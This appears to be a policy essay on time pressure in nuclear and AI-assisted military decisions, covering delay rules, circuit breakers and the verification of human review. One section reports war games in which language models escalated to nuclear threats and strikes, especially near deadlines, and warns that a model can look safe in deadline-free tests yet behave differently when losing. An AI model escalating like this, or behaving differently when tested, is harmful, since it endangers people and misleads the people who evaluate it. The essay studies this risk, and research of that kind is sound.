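Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put people in an American president's place in a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit. The participants were Princeton students and Washington policy professionals, who took part in late 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which hosted the project. In the simulation, warning systems report missiles on their way to the United States, and the participant has 15 minutes to respond. A military aide offers three options for retaliation, which would kill 5 million to 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*.

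Most participants chose one of the strikes, and "only very few decided not to respond", according to Kütt, quoted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. In their seminar summary for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers wrote that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally about an incoming attack.

This is worrying, especially as the participants had 15 minutes, about twice the seven that Bruce Blair's timetable leaves a real president. But descriptions of the project mention no group with a longer deadline, so the study doesn't show whether people would choose differently with more time.

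The list of options may have mattered as much as the time limit. A person given three strike options is likely to pick one, and declining means rejecting everything the staff have prepared. Weiner and Kütt have since worked with the psychologist Paul Slovic and others on how the available options affect such decisions, in a manuscript that Slovic (2026) lists in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. If the list is the main problem, adding the option "wait for the radar report" could help more than allowing five more minutes. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025), and other researchers may be able to look there for signs of this effect.

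### Language models with a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compares war games with and without deadlines, in which the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results come from superseded models.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 125 means nuclear threats or alerts, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 a threat to strike the enemy's homeland and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Nine of the 21 games had no stated deadline, and in the other 12 the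 models were told that the game would end on a particular turn.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Typical peak of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 without a deadline, 900 with one |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | About 850 in both |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

The win counts exclude three games in which a model played a copy of itself. With those games included, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. If the deadline made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand.

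In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and read GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini made a similar mistake twice, predicting restraint from GPT-5.2 just before it launched a nuclear attack.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times the simulation's random accidents had escalated a less extreme choice to that level. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* (2026) reports that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, the study's most quoted figure. In the paper, 95% is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. Models used nuclear weapons less often.

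The deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He argues that the scenarios don't explain the change because each model behaved too consistently across them. This is plausible for GPT-5.2, but rerunning the same scenarios with and without the deadline would test it much better than 21 varied games can.

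The models also had as much opportunity to think on the last turn as on the first, but they were running out of turns. GPT-5.2 was in the position of Moltke in July 1914, who had time to think but believed that his chance of winning was shrinking. The games are therefore evidence about the premium on haste, but they provide little evidence about whether a hurried model reasons badly. They also suggest that a model can look safe in a test with no deadline and behave very differently when it is about to lose.

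Running Payne's games with people would also help, because they might gamble on the last turn as well. Payne did not do this, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive.

### Does faster analysis give people more time?

The strongest argument against slowing the software is that fast analysis leaves people more time to think. If a program does an hour's work in a minute, the commander has 59 more minutes for judgement. A rule that slowed the program would take some of that time away from the commanders it was meant to help.

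Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call the time saved by AI in nuclear early warning an illusion. An officer can't tell from the software's high average accuracy whether a particular alarm is real. The software can make mistakes that no person would make, so the officer can't rely on errors looking suspicious. It may also be unable to explain its answer in a way the officer can follow. Since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, somebody has to check the answer, and checking may take as long as the software saved.

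Whether they are right depends on a simple sum:

net time gained = time the software saves − time needed to check its output

The US Air Force has measured how much time AI saves in planning. In trials at Nellis, its base near Las Vegas, officers and AI programs planned responses to the same simulated problems. According to results it released in early 2026, human teams took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were workable. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best program's plans were workable. This comparison favors the software because it sets the best program against human teams in general, though even a much smaller gap would be impressive. A general said of an earlier round in 2025 that not all of the machine's plans were workable.

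At that speed, the software takes about two minutes and saves 17. The other times in this table are made up for illustration.

| Task | How people check the result | Minutes saved | Minutes to check | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find missile launchers in 1,000 satellite images | Look at the 20 images that the software picked | 995 | 20 | 975 |
| Plan a response to an attack | Read the plan and test its main assumptions | 17 | 5 | 12 |
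| Plan a response to an attack | Work out a new plan and compare | 17 | 19 | −2 |
| Assess a missile warning | Look at the raw sensor data | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Assess a missile warning | Work out why the software raised the alarm | 2.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

The software saves people time when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an analyst can quickly check whether the 20 images it chose from 1,000 show a launcher, but this won't catch launchers that the software missed. To find those, the analyst would have to look at the other 980 images, which would take up nearly all the time saved. The software also saves no time when checking an answer means doing the work again, as is often the case when deciding whether a named man belongs to an armed group.

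Amoroso and colleagues make the stronger case on missile warning, because there is so little time to save. In Blair's timetable the assessment takes three minutes, so any check longer than that leaves the president worse off. Horowitz adds that developers would have to train missile-warning software on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. Its accuracy in a real crisis would be partly a guess. Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, warns that leaders may have no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence they receive.

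Even if software saves time overall, the extra time may come too early to be most useful. Suppose software cuts the assessment by two and a half minutes and no one checks its output. The president's briefing then ends seven and a half minutes after the launch instead of ten, and the deadline for a decision stays at 17 minutes. But ground radars, which provide the best evidence, can't confirm the attack any sooner, so all of the extra time comes before that confirmation. It could still be useful for getting advisers onto the call.

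In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior US arms control official, argues that critics compare AI with conditions no president would have during an attack. He accepts that hours of work by experienced advisers might be better than AI. But a president under attack would have no such advisers and only a few minutes to choose from a short list of prepared strikes, with little chance to ask for a different one. Ford argues that software that could quickly adapt a plan to spare certain targets, and estimate how many civilians the plan would kill, might lead to a better decision than today's procedure does.

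Comparing AI with human performance is a fair test, and the results can count for or against AI. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, Maven identified objects less accurately than human analysts, but in Nevada, software easily outperformed people at planning. The comparison should also cover people and software working together, because a good program can still lead to bad decisions if its users stop checking its output. Ford disagrees with Amoroso and colleagues less than it seems, since he mainly defends software that designs options, while they criticize software that detects missiles. A president can judge a proposed option by examining it, but can't tell from a missile report whether the missile is real.

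A larger problem for the optimistic argument is that commanders may use the time gained for something else. Ford cites a report that an operator using Maven could approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. If the report is right, the time saved went into approving more targets, and people had less time for each decision.

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish this "induced" shortage of time from the "inherent" shortage that a missile's flight time imposes. Their example of an induced shortage is the reported 20-second reviews in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think that reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong and that the army's chosen rules of engagement better explain the outcome. An army can stop rushing its own reviewers, but no agreement can delay a missile already in flight.

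### Which extra minutes help

Extra time helps most when new information arrives during it. With more time, the Patriot crew would probably have seen the computer change its assessment, and a recent photograph would have exposed the error at the school in Minab. A ten-minute delay doesn't help if the next satellite passes overhead in two hours, unless someone can send a drone. The new information also has to come from an independent source, such as a second warning sensor.

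A second reviewer probably also helps, provided she gives her answer before seeing her colleague's. In the comparison with the cadets, members of the public followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time. If two of them judged separately and either could stop the strike, both would follow wrong advice only about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18). For two cadets, the figure would be below 1%. These estimates assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, but the same experiments suggest that they often wouldn't be. Participants were almost as willing to change their answers for a human analyst as for an AI, so a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the target may be swayed by that approval.

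Nuclear decisions that aren't urgent could benefit from the same protection. A researcher quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* argues that a president considering a first nuclear strike should have to consult the cabinet, military advisers and others, because sole authority has little benefit when there is time to talk. The proposal is sensible, though advisers who all work for the president may be reluctant to disagree.

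The case for giving the same person more time with the same information on screen is weaker. Amoroso and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and tend to forget that anything is missing. They also stay close to the first answer they hear. A target list supplies both the story and the first answer. In Kahneman's account, time pressure makes these habits worse, but they persist without it. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes similar distortions in ordinary consumer choices, such as picking a product in a supermarket, where there is no deadline.

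More time should still help someone who knows what to check but hasn't had time to check it. Five minutes lets an officer open the file behind a name, which she can't do in 20 seconds. After that, the benefit probably shrinks quickly unless she learns something new, since even people with unlimited time did little better than guessing in the practice rounds of the aircraft test.

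## Ways to build delay into AI-enabled command and targeting

A rule that slows AI-enabled weapons has to specify what people check during the delay as well as how long it lasts, because a reviewer who learns nothing new gains little from waiting. A few authors have already suggested such rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2022) wants states to limit the duration, area and scale of each use of an autonomous weapon. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, writing for CNAS, proposed an agreement on encounters between autonomous systems. Anisha Mohammed's *Governing Acceleration*, in Oxford Political Review, suggests "structured delays" for especially risky decisions.

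The older arms control measures suggest several more. Rules marked "analogy" in the last column are extrapolations from those measures, not published proposals.

| Older measure | Rule for AI-enabled systems | What it changes | Origin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting before war | A minimum review time or a second approval for high-risk strikes | Raises latency | Mohammed for the general idea; analogy for the details |
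| Quotas on large exercises | A rate cap on strikes | Lowers throughput | Analogy, though close to the ICRC's limit on scale |
| Limits on forces in particular zones | Limits on how long and how far an autonomous weapon may hunt | Brings the decision back to a person sooner | ICRC |
| Removing missiles with short flight times | Keeping autonomous systems away from nuclear forces | Adds decision time | Analogy |
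| De-alerting | Automatic fire stays off until an officer turns it on | Raises the latency of the first shot | Analogy |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | An Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Adds decision time | Horowitz and Scharre |

### Hiring around a review time

Suppose a military strikes 1,000 targets a day, roughly the American pace on the first day of the Iran war, and a new rule requires two people to review each target for 30 minutes. The reviews take 1,000 staff-hours a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. At any moment about 42 of them are on duty, reviewing 21 targets. The rule delays the first strike by half an hour, but after that the strikes come as fast as before.

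A rich country could easily afford enough reviewers to check many targets at once. The American cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003 had more than 2,000 people. A minimum review time would therefore lengthen the wait for each target but wouldn't reduce the number processed per day unless the country ran out of trained reviewers.

A cap on the number of targets a military may strike per day doesn't ensure that officers review each target carefully. A military limited to 200 targets a day couldn't strike more by hiring more officers, but its officers could still approve each target in 20 seconds, as one Israeli officer said he did in Gaza.

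| Rule | Strikes a day | Review of each target by a hurried staff | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 seconds by one person | One, for less than six hours |
| Minimum review time | 1,000 | 30 minutes by two people | 125 |
| Rate cap of 200 a day | 200 | 20 seconds by one person | One, for just over an hour |
| Both | 200 | 30 minutes by two people | 25 |

The two rules also prevent different harms. If 10% of the targets are mistakes and a proper review catches half of them, the review time cuts the wrong strikes from 100 a day to 50. The cap alone cuts them to 20 a day, and both rules together cut them to ten. But if the war goes on, a military under the cap alone will have worked through the same 1,000 targets by the fifth day and made the same 100 mistakes. The cap prevents those mistakes only if something happens in the meantime, such as a ceasefire or a newspaper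 report that the first day's strikes hit a school.

Commanders would look for ways around a cap, as governments did when they split large exercises to stay below the notification threshold. They could count a whole housing block as one target. They could also launch all of the day's 200 strikes in the first minute, which would make the cap useless against a surprise attack. A cap should therefore count weapons fired as well as targets, and apply by the hour as well as by the day.

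Officers can easily get around a required review time by doing the review early. The school in Minab had been on American lists for years, so officers could have given it repeated 30-minute reviews before the war without looking at a recent photograph. Making each approval expire after, say, 48 hours would help, as would requiring at least one piece of evidence newer than the last approval.

Mohammed would reserve the delays for particularly risky decisions, require human review at points where a conflict might escalate, and have independent teams challenge the software's recommendations. If one target in ten is high-risk, limiting the 30-minute review to those targets would require about 13 people instead of 125. But the "high-risk" label would come from the same databases as everything else, and the database in the Minab case listed the school as a military building. A military that reviews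 only its high-risk targets should probably also review a random sample of the others.

Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, would require the software to give a readable explanation of each recommendation before anyone could act on it. This would cause delay as a side effect, because officers would need time to read the explanations. Getto thinks that a person who approves a thousand recommendations in a day is only rubber-stamping them, since an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each. Explanations could help, but language models also write fluent explanations of wrong answers, so a hurried reader might become more confident without being better informed.

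### How long and how far a weapon may hunt

The ICRC's proposed limits on the duration, area and scale of autonomous weapons' use are meant to let people exercise judgement about a specific attack and so obey the laws of war. They would slow fighting only as a side effect.

The longer a weapon can fly, the larger the area it can reach. A one-way attack drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour can reach any point within 33 kilometres in 20 minutes, an area of about 3,500 square kilometres, roughly the size of Cornwall. In two hours it can reach any point within 200 kilometres, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. Flying six times as long puts 36 times the area within reach. An operator might know where the schools and main roads are in the smaller area, and could check it for refugees before launch. Nobody could do the same for the larger area, and much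 of what the operator knew at launch would be out of date two hours later.

A time limit also brings the decision back to a person at regular intervals, which can overload operators. If a unit has 100 drones in the air and a person must renew each one's permission every 20 minutes, the unit has to make 300 decisions an hour, and a single operator would have 12 seconds for each. So a time limit works only with enough operators or with a limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

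The ICRC also wants people to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and a later ICRC position paper (2026) adds that the weapon should destroy or disable itself where necessary. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, goes further and calls for weapons that switch themselves off whenever they lose radio contact with their operators. Horowitz and Scharre warn that without such a rule, leaders who agree on a ceasefire may be unable to recall weapons that are out of contact, much as armies fought the Battle of New Orleans in 1815 after negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

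Radio jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous weapons, because any enemy with a jammer can defeat a drone that switches off when it loses contact. Letting a drone operate alone for a short time, such as five minutes, is a reasonable compromise, since it can then finish an attack that a person approved but can't search for another target.

None of these limits applies to decision-support systems, because a person approves every attack. Amoroso and colleagues want to extend the ICRC's approach to these systems. People would have to be able to judge whether the software's conclusions are true and what would happen if they acted on them. Among other measures, designers would make the software slow down wherever someone has to make a high-stakes judgement. Amoroso and colleagues do not specify how long the delay should be, and a single fixed length would suit very few of these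 decisions.

### Distance from nuclear forces

A slow autonomous weapon that loiters near a nuclear base shortens decision time much as a fast missile does, because it has already covered most of the distance to the base.

If armed drones that fly at 200 kilometres an hour must stay at least 100 kilometres from a base, the people there have half an hour from when a drone crosses that limit until it can attack. At ten kilometres, they have three minutes. The distance helps only if somebody detects the crossing, which is hard with small, low-flying drones.

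Klare and Liang point out that a country would treat even unarmed reconnaissance drones deep inside its territory with great suspicion, since it couldn't be sure that they were unarmed or that an attack wasn't following them. If a software fault made one crash into a missile launcher during a crisis, the country's leaders might mistake the crash for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces.

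Such a rule would be easiest to write for silos and submarine ports, because everyone knows where they are. It would be much harder for mobile launchers and submarines at sea, because a country that declared where drones may not go would reveal where its missiles are. Yet these forces most need protection, because leaders who trust them to survive don't have to launch on warning. The best available rule might cover large regions, such as a whole patrol area for mobile launchers, but a rival would be reluctant to stop watching so much territory.

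Horowitz and Scharre suggested off-limits areas too, though mainly for disputed regions and places with many civilians, such as airliner routes. They warned that governments may see these limits as weakening their territorial claims. They expected the limits to work best where countries already agree that an area is disputed and have some military arrangement there.

They also suggested that nuclear powers keep people in control of every launch decision and forgo uncrewed aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The ban could shorten decision time. A leader who trusts the dead hand can wait out an ambiguous warning, knowing that retaliation will follow if the warning is real. Without it, a leader who fears being killed has more reason to launch early. This is a real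 drawback, but crewed submarines that can retaliate days later provide the same reassurance without the risk that a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake.

Klare and Liang propose a "firebreak" between the computers that detect an attack and those that transmit launch orders, so that a person has to carry the information from one to the other. In Blair's timetable, people already take nine minutes to assess a warning and to alert and brief the president, so the firebreak would mostly preserve an existing delay. That may be the easiest kind of delay to agree on, because nobody has to give up anything they have.

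### Automatic fire, off by default

Some air-defence systems have a manual mode, in which a person approves each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires at anything that meets its criteria. Applying de-alerting to these systems would mean keeping the automatic mode off and making it slow to turn on.

The delay could come from an on-screen setting, which an operator can change in a second, a key that only the ship's captain holds, which might take a minute, or a hardware module that the navy keeps ashore, which would take hours or days to fit. The choice is like that between detargeting a missile and removing its warhead. A rival can't see the setting, whereas an inspector can easily confirm that the module is missing. But removing the module could leave a ship defenceless in a surprise attack.

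In a crisis, two fleets might also rush to turn on automatic mode, a smaller version of the re-alerting race. The rush would be most dangerous if the mode controlled weapons that can attack the other fleet. If it controls only short-range defences, a fleet gains little by turning it on first, because those defences can't hurt anyone who stays out of range. A sensible default would therefore let fleets turn on automatic defence quickly and build the delay into turning on automatic attack.

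### Rules for autonomous systems that meet

Horowitz and Scharre's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement is the most developed of these ideas. Countries would agree on how their autonomous aircraft and ships should behave near one another, tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas, and set up a channel for their militaries to ask each other questions, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress.

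One of their models is prize law, the rules that governed how warships and privateers treated merchant ships from the Middle Ages to the nineteenth century. Captains were out of contact with their governments for months, as an autonomous vessel might be for hours. The rules set out which ships they could attack, how to mark their own ships and what to do about the crews.

The main attraction of an agreement to keep drones a fixed distance from warships is that a country could check a rival's compliance by watching whether its drones turn away, without seeing their code. Software is also better than a human captain at keeping an exact distance. If the limit were five kilometres, a drone flying at 50 metres a second would take 100 seconds to reach the ship after crossing it, which would give the crew time to call the other side or fire a warning flare. Like the fixed distances that the Soviet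 navy wanted in 1972, the limit has the drawback that a country could send its drones right up to it.

Horowitz and Scharre also describe a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous system fires only after someone fires at it. A country could announce this posture on its own and suggest that others do the same. If every country followed it, no autonomous system would fire the first shot.

Whether a shoot-second rule would hold depends on how much damage the first shot does. An owner who would lose 10% of a drone fleet in a surprise attack can accept shooting second, but one who would lose 80% has a strong incentive to shoot first and will be tempted to cheat, or to define "fired at" so loosely that it includes a radar signal. Horowitz and Scharre give the historical example of prize law, which required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships. Surfacing exposed them to gunfire,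 and in the First World War their crews stopped obeying the law. A shoot-second rule would probably also need to keep opposing forces a minimum distance apart, so that waiting for the first shot isn't fatal.

Countries might also mark their systems with lights, paint or radio signals that show how much they do without a person. This could help a captain judge whether a strange manoeuvre was deliberate. But the markings would be easy to fake, and even accurate ones could mislead. Horowitz and Scharre observe that people have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and a foreign crew would have much less information.

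### The five-second pause

Financial markets already use automatic delays to stop programs from reacting to one another too fast, most famously during the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of 500 large American companies' shares. The program had no limit on price or speed, so it sold much faster than buyers arrived. Offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000. At around 2.40 p.m. the price dropped 5% in five minutes. This account comes from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an official who worked on the government inquiry.

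Then the exchange's computers stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and enough of them offered to buy. It said in separate testimony that the price rose from about 1,056 to 1,097 in the next three minutes, a gain of almost 4%.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which two US market regulators set up after the crash, concluded that the pause "worked effectively". The timing supports this, although a single crash can't show what the price would have done without the pause.

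The trading pause worked because the contract traded on only one exchange, so one company could stop everyone at the same instant, and no trader could take advantage of another who had paused. It also helped that some traders wanted to buy at the low price and needed only a moment to place their orders.

The same afternoon provides evidence of what happens without a common pause. Individual shares traded on many exchanges, and many firms had their own automatic pauses, which started at different times. While the E-Mini was recovering, hundreds of shares and funds plunged, some to a penny, before they recovered as well. Berman compared this to a stadium where everyone can see if the whole crowd sits or stands, but not if only half of it stands.

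In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre observes that regulators can halt markets with circuit breakers, but battlefields have no equivalent. No authority can halt both armies at once, as an exchange can halt all its traders, and an army that pauses alone exposes itself to attack. A pause also wouldn't stop missiles already in flight. And a collapsing defence usually attracts more attacks, whereas a falling price attracts buyers who push it back up.

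A military can still install circuit breakers on its own weapons to protect itself from its own mistakes. For example, a drone swarm could stop attacking and call its operator after ten shots in a minute, or if the number of enemies it detects suddenly doubles. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee similarly questioned whether a trading program should ever sell at drastically lower prices "without a pause for human review". An enemy might deliberately trigger the breaker by sending a crowd of decoys, so the breaker should stop the swarm from attacking but not from defending itself.

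The committee's doubts about timing apply to weapons as well. It worried that five seconds was only long enough for other programs to respond, and wanted regulators to consider a longer second pause if the first attracted no buyers. But it thought the existing one-hour halt for the whole stock market was too long and might add to the uncertainty, and suggested ten minutes instead. A five-second pause in a drone battle would likewise give only software time to respond. It could still help if the software used the time to take another sensor reading, which might show that a supposed missile flame was sunlight.

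US exchanges also introduced a five-minute pause in trading a large company's shares if their price moved 10% within five minutes. One mistaken trade could trigger the pause, and everyone then had to wait even if buyers had already returned. The committee preferred to let trading continue within a band of prices and impose the full pause only if buyers failed to return. A targeting review could work similarly, ending as soon as a fresh photograph or a second sensor confirms the target and lasting the full 30 minutes only if nothing does.

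### Where a delay would cost lives

A 30-minute review would be nearly free for some targets and disastrous for others. The times in this table are illustrations.

| Situation | Time before the chance or danger passes | Effect of a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| A barracks on a list that is years old | Weeks | Protects civilians at almost no military cost |
| A suspected militant at home | Hours or days | Protects him and his neighbours if the suspicion is wrong; he may sometimes escape |
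| A nuclear missile launcher in a conventional war | Minutes to hours | Helps the launcher survive, which makes its owner less likely to launch early |
| A rocket crew preparing to fire on a town | Ten minutes | Lets the rockets fly |
| Soldiers under fire who ask for an air strike | Minutes | Costs soldiers' lives |
| A missile about to hit a ship | 30 to 90 seconds | Loses the ship |

Missile defence is the clearest case for an exception to a required delay. A missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's radar 25 kilometres away will hit the ship in 83 seconds. One that flies three times as fast will hit in 28 seconds. A crew might approve one shot in that time, but not twenty.

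*Speed Kills* (Altmann and Sauer, 2016) argues for banning autonomous weapons because "slow is good" when a crisis is getting out of hand, but it treats automatic defences as a separate category. Such defences are stationary or mounted on ships and trailers, fire mostly at incoming munitions, and repeat programmed actions in fairly predictable surroundings, whereas an autonomous combat drone moves around in search of targets.

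ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A tank is always a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry commuters by the afternoon. The proposal would allow missile defence, but it is too broad to serve as an exception to a delay rule. The ICRC designed it to protect civilians, and an automatic attack on a warship or an early-warning radar might kill no civilians and still start a war. An exception meant to preserve crisis stability should cover only munitions in flight.

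Even that exception could allow automatic fire on aircraft, because a computer determines what counts as a missile. In 2003 the Patriot's criteria were broad enough to include a British Tornado jet. Militaries could reduce this risk by allowing automatic fire only in airspace closed to other aircraft, and by setting criteria that match the missiles the enemy has. The exception should also be defined by the target rather than the launcher, since some naval interceptors can also attack ships.

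Fleeting targets are harder, because commanders can describe almost any target as fleeting. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish inherent shortages of time from induced ones. The rocket crew is an inherent case, since people in the town will die if nobody acts within ten minutes. A suspected militant who is at home tonight can usually be found tomorrow, so if his commanders insist on striking tonight, the shortage is mostly induced. For inherent cases, lawyers and analysts can do much of the review before a battle by agreeing on what a rocket launcher looks like and which areas are free of civilians. The officer on duty then only has to confirm that the target is a launcher in one of those areas.

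For other cases, a simple comparison shows when a delay is worth having. A review saves lives overall if:

share of strikes that are mistakes × share of mistakes the review catches × deaths per mistaken strike > deaths per strike caused by waiting

If 10% of strikes are mistakes, the review catches half and each mistaken strike kills three people, the left side is 0.15. Reviewing 100 strikes then saves 15 lives. Waiting to bomb an old barracks does almost no harm, so the review is clearly worthwhile. If a platoon under fire loses one soldier for every half hour without air support, reviewing 100 strikes still saves 15 lives, but the delay leads to about 100 deaths. A two-minute check that the coordinates aren't the platoon's own would be much better, because the delay would lead to about seven deaths per 100 strikes and mistakes of that kind are common in close fighting.

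The calculation counts a foreign civilian and a friendly soldier equally, which few commanders do. The share of mistakes that a review catches is also very hard to estimate.

### Overrides that become routine

Every workable rule needs an override for emergencies, and people will use it more and more. The European notice rules had an exemption for snap exercises, and NATO governments accused Russia of exploiting it. An officer who insists on the full review will get the blame if soldiers die or the target escapes, but officers rarely have to explain why they called a strike urgent. Amoroso and colleagues describe a similar imbalance for officers who reject the software's advice, and cite an Israeli source who said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

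A fixed limit on overrides would be simple, but a commander who used them all early in the day might have to let a platoon die later. It would be better for each override to reduce the number of strikes allowed the next day. Under a cap of 200 strikes a day, for example, each urgent strike could take two from the next day's allowance, so 50 urgent strikes would leave 100. Missile defence and support for troops under fire would always be exempt. A commander could then save the platoon without hesitation, but would have fewer strikes the next day after labelling a target such as an old barracks urgent.

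Commanders would respond by claiming that more of their strikes support troops under fire. Someone outside the chain of command would therefore need to check a sample of those claims within a few days, while the drone video and radio recordings still exist.

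## Checking that a state keeps to a delay

A military's own auditors can replay drone video and question the officer who called a strike urgent, but a rival government usually can't. It will believe the military is keeping to a promised delay only if it can see some sign of the delay from outside or is allowed to send in inspectors.

### What inspectors used to look at

Most of the older delays involved large objects in known places. When American crews took their bombers off alert in 1991, satellites could photograph the empty ramps. An inspector could count the tanks behind a depot fence, or confirm that a warhead was miles from its missile. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

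Inspectors distinguished the permitted SS-25 missile from the banned SS-20 by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that trained experts can check such measurements independently. No comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will do harm.

A minimum review time may be only a number in a settings file. An officer can change it from 1,800 seconds to 30, and a network can copy the change to every command post the same night. Inspecting the software doesn't solve this, because the army can load a different version after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suggest devices that monitor the software continuously and report any change. But they warn that a routine update on the eve of a war would also set off the device, and other countries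 might mistake the update for cheating.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would catch most cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why governments seldom allow such inspections. Inspections must be likely enough to expose cheating to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build more weapons. In their model, two rivals could always find a deal if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

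Suppose a government would gain 10 by secretly switching off a delay and lose 30 if its rival found out. On average, it would lose by cheating once the chance of discovery exceeded 25% (10 ÷ 40). If inspectors need four visits a year to reach 25%, but would learn enough about the command posts from more than two to make an attack attractive, no number of visits suits both governments. If each visit reveals less, so that the safe limit is six, they can agree on four, five or six.

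Iraq shows that a state may refuse inspections even when it has little to hide. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without the owner's permission.

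According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is most severe when the forbidden activity is small and quick, resembles a permitted one, and takes place close to other secrets. A hurried target review fits this description well, because it looks almost the same as a careful review and happens in a room where war plans are kept.

Better analysis can make inspection riskier for the inspected state. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that such a state has to consider what a rival's future software might infer from the records it hands over today. The paper is about limits on AI training, but targeting records would be at least as revealing. Governments also have to decide how much doubt about compliance to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from seismologists,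 and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

### Opening the record afterwards

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a way to check that a human made a decision without watching it happen. The method is meant for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones.

The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander are, perhaps from physical keys they each carry. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a short code called a hash from the record and stamps it with the time. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. The console then sends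 the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, and that box logs when the weapon fired.

The state keeps the record, and an international organisation collects only the hashes and time stamps. Months later, when the record has lost most of its military value, the organisation can ask for it, compute the hash again and see whether it matches the one collected earlier. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, suggests selecting attacks for checking either at random or after a challenge. Grounds for a challenge could include a suspiciously fast reaction, or a swarm split into so many groups that controlling them would take an unrealistic number of operators.

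A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, and the time stamps show that the command came before the shot. Checking a review time would also require a time stamp for when the reviewer opened the file. Even then, the record would not show whether she spent the half hour studying it.

Random checks would be good at catching a state that often hurried its reviews. If the state hurried 10% of them and the organisation checked 50 records at random, it would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one hurried review. If the state hurried only 2%, the chance would fall to 64%.

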